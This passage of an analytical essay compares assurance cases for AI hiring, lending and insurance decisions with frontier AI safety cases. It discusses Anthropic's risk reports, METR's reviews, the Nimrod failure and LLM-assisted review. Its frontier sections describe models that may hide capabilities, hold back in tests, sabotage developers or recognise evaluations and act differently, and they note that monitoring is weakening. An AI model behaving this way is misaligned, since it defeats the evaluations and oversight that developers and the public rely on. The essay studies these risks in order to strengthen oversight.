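California's separate employment rules give employers another reason to collect evidence. If a worker or applicant claims that an automated system discriminated, the quality, scope and results of any bias testing are relevant to the case, and so is a lack of testing. An employer could show the court a thorough assurance case, but might find its results harder to use in its defence if it had kept them secret, as Workday did.

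The federal government has been moving the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. The changes to credit rules described earlier followed from the same policy. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act still lets workers and applicants sue over disparate impact.

An employer sued under Title VII may have to make part of an assurance argument. Once a plaintiff proves that a hiring test disadvantages a protected group, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. That is close to the warehouse employer's first claim, that the score predicts performance. But the employer has to make this argument only after people have lost jobs, and only if someone can afford to sue and can get the data.

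### Guidance without a duty in Britain

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published the clearest official advice on assurance cases. *Annexe 5* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions describes how to build a case from goals, claims, arguments and evidence. It recommends starting when a project begins and suggests that vendors offer customers a set of evidence in advance. Applicants could receive a short summary while auditors see the full version, with confidential evidence held separately. Such an arrangement might have given Workday's customers more than a fact sheet.

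One of the ICO's sample claims is that the outcome a model predicts does not reflect "underlying structural biases or discrimination". The warehouse employer would have to explain how it kept managers' prejudices out of its performance ratings, and attach the records. For the claim that a system is robust, the ICO suggests arguing that its developers trained it on deliberately difficult examples, and giving evidence that they did. This example is weaker because only a test of the finished system can show whether the training worked.

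Companies don't have to follow this advice. Their legal duties come from data protection law, which requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies can generally make important decisions about people without meaningful human involvement if they tell those people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

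The government wants a market of outside companies that check AI systems. Its 2025 roadmap starts with a voluntary code of ethics, work on the skills that assessors need and an £11 million innovation fund. The government put off formal accreditation, partly because standards for AI are still immature. The roadmap may eventually produce better assessors, but it doesn't oblige an employer or insurer to hire one.

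New York City's bias audit law is narrower than any of these regimes, but it is stricter in requiring both an independent test and a public summary.

| Regime | Evidence before launch | Explicit argument | Outside review | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk uses | Partly: documents must demonstrate compliance | None required before launch for these uses | A short entry in a public database |
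| Colorado's 2024 act, now replaced | Impact assessment | Not required, though "reasonable care" invited one | Only if the attorney general asked | A general statement on the company's website |
| Colorado's 2026 act, from January 2027 | None, beyond the developer's description of the system | No | Only through enforcement | A notice that the company uses the system |
| California's privacy rules | Risk assessment, unless people are sufficiently involved | Partly: risks weighed against benefits | Only if the agency asks | No |
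| US federal discrimination law | None required | In court, after proof of unequal outcomes | By the court | Only what emerges in court |
| UK data protection law | Impact assessment for high-risk uses | Suggested in guidance | Voluntary | No |

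## How does this compare with safety cases for frontier AI?

Some developers of frontier AI publish arguments that the risk from their models is acceptable. The developers are worried about catastrophes, which one influential framework, quoted by Feakins and colleagues, defines as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".

Developers mostly use two kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is too weak to cause serious harm, even if it or its user tries to. In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model might be capable enough, but claims that training, filters and monitoring keep the risk low. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a sketch of the first kind, in which the developer names several capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. The sketch comes with a warning that a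 real case built this way might not be sound.

Employers can't make much use of an inability argument. They buy screening software because it can affect who gets an interview, which means it can also harm a capable applicant.

### From risk model to test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks the capabilities for dangerous cyberattacks. It uses the CAE notation to break the main claim into more and more specific claims until evidence can support each one. The template connects three things developers already use: risk models, which describe how harm could happen; proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack; and tests of what the model can do. The example in the table is invented.

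| Step | What the developer claims | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The worst realistic case is an amateur who uses the model to shut down a hospital's network | A criminal gang might gain more from the model than an amateur would |
| Proxy task | Anyone who could do that could also break into a simpler practice network | The practice network requires a skill that the real attack doesn't |
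| Test result | None of 40 amateurs using the model broke into the practice network in two days | Two days was too short, or the model held back |

The argument in the table reads from bottom to top. The amateurs failed at the easier task, so they would also fail to attack the hospital. If the hospital attack is the worst realistic case, the model doesn't create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

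The warehouse employer wants a high score on its test to predict success in the job, whereas the developer wants failure on its test to predict failure in the real world. Failure on a test can have many causes besides a lack of ability, so the developer has to show that the testers gave the model good tools, enough time and skilled help.

Feakins and colleagues found a gap in the template published by Goemans and colleagues. The template cites evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining how the evidence supports it. A reader can't tell why tests of known kinds of attack should rule out new ones. Goemans and colleagues offer the template as a proof of concept and acknowledge that many specifics are uncertain.

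Inability arguments have also become harder to make since 2024. In June 2026, METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR couldn't establish a limit from the tests alone. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. A developer whose model passes the available tests has to build harder ones or turn to safeguards.

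### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed examples of such arguments in practice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties the company might later have under its own safety policy. They rated the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as "very low, but not fully negligible". They released the report with two reviews, one by colleagues and one by METR.

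Two larger reports followed in February and August 2026. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

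According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the 186-page report. It also revised an assessment concerning known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A gap like this can make a safeguards argument fail even if the model hasn't changed.

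The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the structure of an assurance case, with eight numbered claims. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

Four kinds of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic rates misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each kind of evidence, so much of the extra confidence has to come from combining them. Combining them helps if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each would miss a badly misaligned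 model one time in five. If they fail independently, all four would miss it one time in 625, but if a model that hides its aims well could get past all four, the chance would still be one in five.

### METR's reviews

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tended to agree that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and training. Because their judgement depended on limited capabilities, the difficulty of finding an upper limit on those capabilities is more serious.

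The October review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its next assessment. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

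More access didn't mean the public saw more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

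Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, METR shares a research centre with some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR publicly found Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in six months, which is evidence against the suggestion that it is too friendly to criticise the company. But Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

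Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic concern that companies seldom make standardised safety claims that outsiders could check, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Even a reviewer with perfect access would therefore have to rely heavily on judgement.

### Models that recognise tests

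A misaligned model could behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this undermines the evidence from evaluations and gets harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models will probably conceal it better. In March, METR (2026) raised the same problem as its main disagreement with Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's August list of limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

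The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, but a developer can't assume that it behaved the same, and needs separate evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

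Safeguards only partly avoid the problem. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, but AISI finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

The language models that read CVs can also recognise tests, but the researchers in the earlier hiring audit could disguise theirs fairly easily. It is harder to test whether a model would sabotage its developer, because the tester must create an opportunity that looks real but is harmless.

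### How much can a clean test record prove?

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate *p*, and testers run *n* independent trials that resemble real use. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

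| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 1 per cent | 300 |
| Below 0.1 per cent | 3,000 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |

In the hospital example, even if all 40 amateurs fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a model given 10 million tasks a day would fail about ten times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure does, since it could be a deleted file or an attack on a power station.

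The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and representative. If testers make 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 situations, and the model treats every version of a situation alike, they have only 30 independent trials and a bound of 10 per cent. The evidence can also shrink if the model recognises tests. Suppose it identifies 96 per cent of 3,000 trials as possible tests, and a sceptic excludes those. The remaining 120 trials raise the bound from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent, and this higher bound still assumes that they resemble real use.

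Frontier developers therefore can't establish safety just by counting outcomes in trials. They also have to explain why the model is safe, for instance by arguing that it lacks a skill an attack requires, and each of these arguments can be wrong in ways that more trials wouldn't reveal.

Employers and lenders can measure harms much more easily than frontier AI developers can, because the harms they deal with are common. A limit on wrongful refusals might be 10 per cent rather than one in a million. A lender can tell whether it is near such a limit from a few hundred well-chosen cases, and a year's records may contain thousands of cases.

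But large records don't settle whether the decisions are fair. They usually lack the outcomes of people who were refused, and they can include very small groups. Among the 60 warehouse applicants who disclosed a disability, even a perfect record would show only that the error rate was below about 5 per cent. More data also can't resolve some disagreements. In the earlier lending example, a flag was equally reliable for both groups of borrowers, but creditworthy people in one group were four times as likely to get one. With half a million creditworthy applicants in each group, the lender could measure those flag rates to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but it would still have to choose which measure of fairness to put first.

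### The two practices side by side

| | Decisions about people | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Many separate losses, which may fall mostly on one group | Rare events that could kill thousands |
| Available outcomes | Plentiful, but missing for people refused | Tests and smaller incidents, with no series of catastrophes to count |
| Baseline | The existing process, usually human | The world without the model, or an earlier model |
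| Adversaries | Fraudsters, and applicants who tailor their CVs | Attackers, and possibly the model itself |
| Part played by affected people | Some can join a panel, correct data or appeal | Almost everyone is affected, and nobody has an individual decision to appeal |
| Outside review | Rare, with New York's audits and Upstart's monitor as exceptions | METR's reviews of Anthropic, on terms the company agreed to |
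| Legal force | No duty to write a case, but discrimination law applies to the decisions | Largely the company's own policy |

The baseline for comparison is weaker for frontier AI. A lender can measure the faults of human loan officers. A developer that compares a new model with the last one relies on the last one having caused no catastrophe, which is poor evidence of safety if the new model can do things the old one couldn't.

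Affected people are also harder to include in a frontier safety case. Porter and colleagues' argument pattern has a rule that no group may bear only risk. A frontier developer would struggle to satisfy it, because people who never use the model could still die in an attack it made possible. The developer could point to wider benefits such as new medicines, but the pattern would require evidence that those people will receive them.

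A rejected job applicant can sue under discrimination law whatever the employer's policy says, while a frontier developer can rewrite its own commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a critic's complaint that Anthropic's revised policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that it needed the flexibility. He may be right, but a safety case has less force if its failure has no definite consequence.

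Both practices can apply to the same model. The warehouse employer's software might run on a frontier model whose developer has published a long risk report. The report would be almost no help to the employer, because it covers catastrophes, and ranking mothers too low isn't one by the developer's definition. The employer's case wouldn't cover the risks in that report, such as cyberattacks.

### Have frontier developers borrowed only the name?

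Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI neglect much of what makes the method work in older industries. Researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the method's record in nuclear power and aviation, but that justification fails if they leave out the techniques behind the record.

Feakins and colleagues think the main omission is that safety cases for frontier AI often don't cover the system's whole life. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument for its safety. Much of the frontier literature concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues would start earlier, for example with whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

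They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. For example, it is unclear whether a badly specified goal that developers give a model counts as a hazard from the start, or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. A safety engineer would record the goal early in a hazard log, assign someone to deal with it and track the remaining risk.

The top goal in their own sketch is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". One branch deals with deceptive models, and another with models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

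One reply is that practice has already moved in this direction. Anthropic's August report includes claims about how it trained its models, and covers monitoring during training and a review before staff use a model internally. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some of the earlier papers briefly discuss development.

A better reply is that the engine comparison has limits. Engineers choose each part of an engine and can usually explain what it does. Developers choose a model's data and training method, but much of its behaviour emerges from training, and they can't yet trace most of it to particular decisions. The safety argument therefore has to rely less on careful design and more on tests. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly on such systems.

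One proposal is to use the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This is harder to apply when the harm could be the end of humanity, because almost any effort might seem proportionate. The principle also leaves much of the judgement to a company that profits from release. Nuclear regulators can challenge such judgements, but frontier AI has no equally established oversight.

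I think the criticism is right about hazard logs and early decisions, which cost little compared with training a frontier model. I am less sure that these would have changed any conclusion. The evidence in Feakins and colleagues' sketch comes from the existing frontier literature, so the sketch organises that evidence better but doesn't strengthen it.

### What each could borrow

Vendors of hiring or credit software could copy how METR handles confidential information. A reviewer would see the full test results, publish a conclusion, and state what the vendor had removed and whether the conclusion depended on the removed material. The vendor would have to give up its veto over the conclusion, because otherwise customers might see only the favourable reviews.

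Firms that use AI for these decisions could also write down how their evidence might mislead. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models have hidden abilities or recognise when they are being tested. A lender could note that refused applicants have no repayment records, that some groups are too small to measure, and that reviewers may copy the score.

Frontier developers could learn more from the practice of sampling real decisions. The insurer in the earlier example investigates a random selection of claims that its software didn't flag. A developer could likewise have people read a random selection of sessions that its monitor passed, without telling them the monitor's verdict, and estimate how many problems the monitor misses. If they read 3,000 sessions and found no serious problem, the upper bound on the rate of serious problems would again be 0.1 per cent. A sample of that size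 could not rule out a one-in-a-million catastrophe, but it would give useful information about the smaller failures that might precede one.

Frontier AI developers could also word their thresholds so that two informed readers would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The warehouse employer's alarm, for example, goes off at a stated number of CVs. By contrast, METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data but could say only that it was plausible the models had crossed the early warning threshold.

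When Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that the comparison fails because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Giving the evaluators a similar position would require a law that also covers what happens when they disagree with the company.

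## Does the method give justified confidence?

An assurance case takes months of skilled work, and an employer or a frontier developer could spend that time on more testing instead. Few researchers have measured which is the better use of time. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the empirical evidence for the method's value "is weak". They work at the University of York, which developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for writing such cases, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

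The main study that Habli and colleagues cite, published by NASA in 2017, collected seven claims that supporters make, such as that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods and organise information better. Its evidence came entirely from earlier publications and interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Many practitioners are positive, but an engineer who has spent a year on a safety case has a motive to believe that the work was worthwhile. Habli and colleagues call the published accounts of successful big projects "little more than detailed anecdotes".

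Better evidence is hard to get. Burr and Leslie point out that safety cases mostly cover disasters too rare to show whether the cases prevent them, and that practice varies widely between industries. They expect similar difficulties with ethical assurance cases. That may be too pessimistic for hiring and lending, where wrongful refusals are common enough to count, but nobody seems to have used such counts to test whether assurance cases work.

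Habli and colleagues propose comparing safety cases with rival methods, such as a detailed log of hazards or a strict technical standard, because the money spent on a safety case could pay for other safety work. One of their hypotheses is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for an aircraft's wheel brakes, but reduces safety incidents when software steers a pilotless aircraft around an airport. If this hypothesis is correct, and the difference is due to the novelty of the technology, the method should suit AI decisions about people, for which few settled standards exist.

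### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of a safety case is that of the RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a pipe at about 400 degrees. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

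The safety case should have exposed the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". The fire hazard, H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "tolerable".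 QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. An employer could make the same mistake about software that has ranked CVs for five years without a lawsuit. The people who knew the aircraft best had no chance to object to the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped draw it up and very few there knew it existed.

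In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepts full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures, and apologises.

Nimrod is evidence that a safety case can make people less safe by reassuring them. But it is a single example, famous because it failed, so it can't show how often this happens. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He still calls the method "invaluable", though he wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety.

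### Objections to the method

Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage confirmation bias. An author who has to show that a system is safe looks for supporting evidence and tends to ignore the rest. For example, an employer might stop looking once its software's impact ratios pass, and never check how the software treats agency workers.

Anyone who wants approval has this bias, including a company that fills in a compliance checklist. An explicit argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) tries to build this criticism into the writing. After each level of the argument, the safety case writer lists possible challenges and deals with them before continuing. In Hawkins's example of an insulin pump, the writer first proposes to show that the pump is safe by addressing low blood sugar, high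 blood sugar and infection, then looks for reasons why these might not be enough before developing any of them. This is sensible, but an illustration can't show whether real writers would find more faults this way.

Critics also complain that long documents hide gaps. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up checking mainly how it is presented. Haddon-Cave describes consultants who padded safety cases to justify their invoices, and GSN diagrams yards long.

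The remedy is a short safety case that states its gaps first. A single page could list each claim with its limit, the latest result and the number of unanswered doubts. If the first page of the Nimrod case had stated that 40 per cent of the hazards were still open, it would have been harder to get the case accepted at the handover meetings.

The objection about self-interest is that the company that gains from approval usually writes the case. But that company also knows the system best, and having outsiders write the case can cause other problems. A senior railway inspector told the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services and their regulator to write the safety cases, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. For hiring software, the closest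 equivalent is for the employer to write the case with its recruiters, using the vendor's evidence, and for somebody else to judge it.

### How a defeater changes a conclusion

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a way of writing cases that places defeaters beside the claims they threaten. Confidence grows as the case's writer answers them, and unanswered defeaters stay in the case as risks.

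Suppose the invented home insurer claims that no more than 10 per cent of its refusals are wrong. Colleagues recheck 400 refusals and disagree with 24 of them, or 6 per cent, which supports the claim. Then someone records as a defeater that the colleagues knew these were refusals and may have deferred to the original decision. A new team rechecks 200 other refusals, mixed with approvals, without knowing which is which. The team would have paid 30 of the 200, or 15 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 11 and 21 per cent, so the insurer has to withdraw its claim.

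Pooling the two reviews would have been a mistake, because the defeater removes the reason for trusting the first one. The insurer would have counted 54 wrong refusals in 600, or 9 per cent, and kept the claim.

The insurer is more likely to find such flaws if a separate team is assigned to argue against the case, because otherwise the people who designed the first review have to criticise their own work. The team's objections should go into the case unedited, and a manager outside the project should decide whether the authors have answered them. Useless objections are easy to write. Viger's example of a useless defeater is that some factor might not have been considered, which is true of every case. A useful defeater identifies what is wrong, where it is and which claim it threatens.

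### Why multiplying confidence can mislead

Some researchers would also, with good reason, attach a number to the confidence a case provides. Aircraft software guidelines drop from 71 objectives to 26 for much less critical code, and Rushby (2017) argues that people need some measure of how much assurance they lose. A lender that wants a lighter case for small overdrafts than for mortgages has the same problem. By 2017, two NASA researchers had examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence.

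The simplest calculation is to multiply. Suppose the warehouse employer is 95 per cent confident in each of the four claims that support its top claim. Multiplying gives 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, but only if the claims are independent. If all four depend on the same applicant records, they may be true or false together, and the employer's confidence that all are true would be 95 per cent. If no two of them could be false at once, it would be 80 per cent. In general, with *c*ᵢ for the confidence in each claim,

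1 − Σ(1 − *c*ᵢ) ≤ confidence that every claim is true ≤ the smallest *c*ᵢ

(the lower limit is zero if the sum exceeds 1).

The gap is small with four claims, but it grows quickly as claims are added. With 20 claims at 95 per cent each, multiplying gives 36 per cent, but overall confidence could be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent. An employer that divides its four claims into 20 can therefore appear much less confident than one that leaves them vague. The employer should in principle be surer of each narrower claim, but people who estimate confidence by judgement may well write 95 per cent every time.

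Leaving out a claim, by contrast, raises the result. If the employer forgot about disabled applicants and omitted the claim about them, its result would rise from 81 to 86 per cent.

Rushby is more optimistic about probabilities than many in the field, but accepts that there is no generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof. Until there is one, an employer can give figures for what it has measured, with margins of error, and describe its other doubts in words. For example, writing "We don't know whether managers' ratings of older supervisors are fair" is more informative than lowering the stated confidence from 95 to 90 per cent.

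### What makes a review independent?

QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows that an independent adviser is no use if it doesn't read the documents. The Ladbroke Grove inquiry heard a similar complaint that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of hiring software would make the same mistake if they confirmed that the employer had a bias audit but didn't open any low-ranked CVs. Reviewers need access to the raw records and should choose their own sample.

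Payment is a harder problem because the company usually pays the reviewer, so a reviewer who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could choose the reviewer from a list, and the company could pay a fixed fee whatever the verdict. Employers that use the same vendor could share the cost of reviewing the parts they have in common.

Reviewers need several kinds of knowledge to be competent. A statistician may not notice that a performance measure poorly reflects a supervisor's work, and a recruiter may not notice that a sample is too small. Yu and colleagues point out that reviewers also usually know less about the system than its developers. A regulator could test reviewing firms by giving them a case with five planted flaws. If a firm found only one, its failure to find flaws in other cases would be weak evidence that those cases were sound.

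People affected by a decision should be able to challenge the case too. They are in much the same position as the Nimrod's crews, who bore the risk and mostly didn't know a safety case existed. An insurer could invite evidence from charities that hear many complaints, record it as a possible defeater and publish its response in the next version of the case.

### What to publish

Outsiders can't challenge a case they never see, but publishing everything would help people cheat. If the insurer disclosed that its software flags claims above $5,000 without receipts, fraudsters would claim $4,900. Learning that the software flags 5 per cent of honest claimants wouldn't help them. The insurer could therefore publish the case's claims, limits, test methods and results for each group, and show the fraud rules only to the reviewer. The same division would protect most trade secrets. A vendor can keep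 its model's design private and still disclose how often the model rejects capable people, even if the figure hurts sales.

Publishing the list of defeaters is a harder trade-off. An employer that writes "we may be missing disabled applicants" creates evidence that those applicants could use in court. If it expects the list to become public, it may record only harmless doubts, and the case would be much less useful for finding faults. Having a reviewer read the full list and publish an independent account of the serious doubts would reduce this problem, but a court might still order the employer to hand over the list.

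### Cases written or reviewed by AI

Language models could make assurance arguments much cheaper to produce and assess. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a survey done for NASA, covers 14 works on the idea, eight of which tested how well it worked. Some of the tests only asked a model questions about notations whose manuals are online. In another, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But the examples in such tests came from papers old enough to be in the models' training data, so the models may have been repeating text from that data. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy".

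Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared GPT-4o's assurance cases with human-written versions from two collections. GPT-4o's statements matched 75 per cent of the human ones in one collection and 99 per cent in the other. The links between statements matched much less closely, scoring 0.50 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

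The first result probably overstates GPT-4o's performance. The published definition of a match sets no minimum similarity, and the average similarity of the texts was about 0.1 or less, so GPT-4o could score well just by writing enough statements. The comparison also used only seven human cases, and the researchers had to ask GPT-4o for the links separately. Still, bad links would be a serious fault, and a reader who checks the statements one at a time could easily miss them.

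Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases from health care, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1. The models found some real faults but sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

The most encouraging results come from using models to suggest defeaters. Viger reports an assessment of 171 AI-written defeaters and a study in which eight practitioners used the tool. The practitioners added about 32 per cent of the suggestions to their cases. About 5 per cent of the suggestions could not be fixed, for instance because they were irrelevant or incoherent, and only about half specified what was wrong, where and why.

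These tests used models that are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) asks whether people write good cases despite the struggle or because of it, and better models wouldn't settle that question. If a team learns where its system is weak by struggling to write the case, a flawless AI draft would take away the main benefit. Haddon-Cave complained that the ministry's Nimrod team had "outsourced its thinking", and a team can do that with software as easily as with a contractor.

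For now, it is safer to have people write the case and a model attack it. As Viger argues, a model's mistake in attacking the case creates false doubt, which takes up some of the staff's reading time, whereas a mistake in an AI-written argument can create false confidence. An employer still shouldn't be reassured if the model runs out of objections, because in the study with practitioners about 23 per cent of the defeaters came only from people, and about 30 per cent came only from the model.
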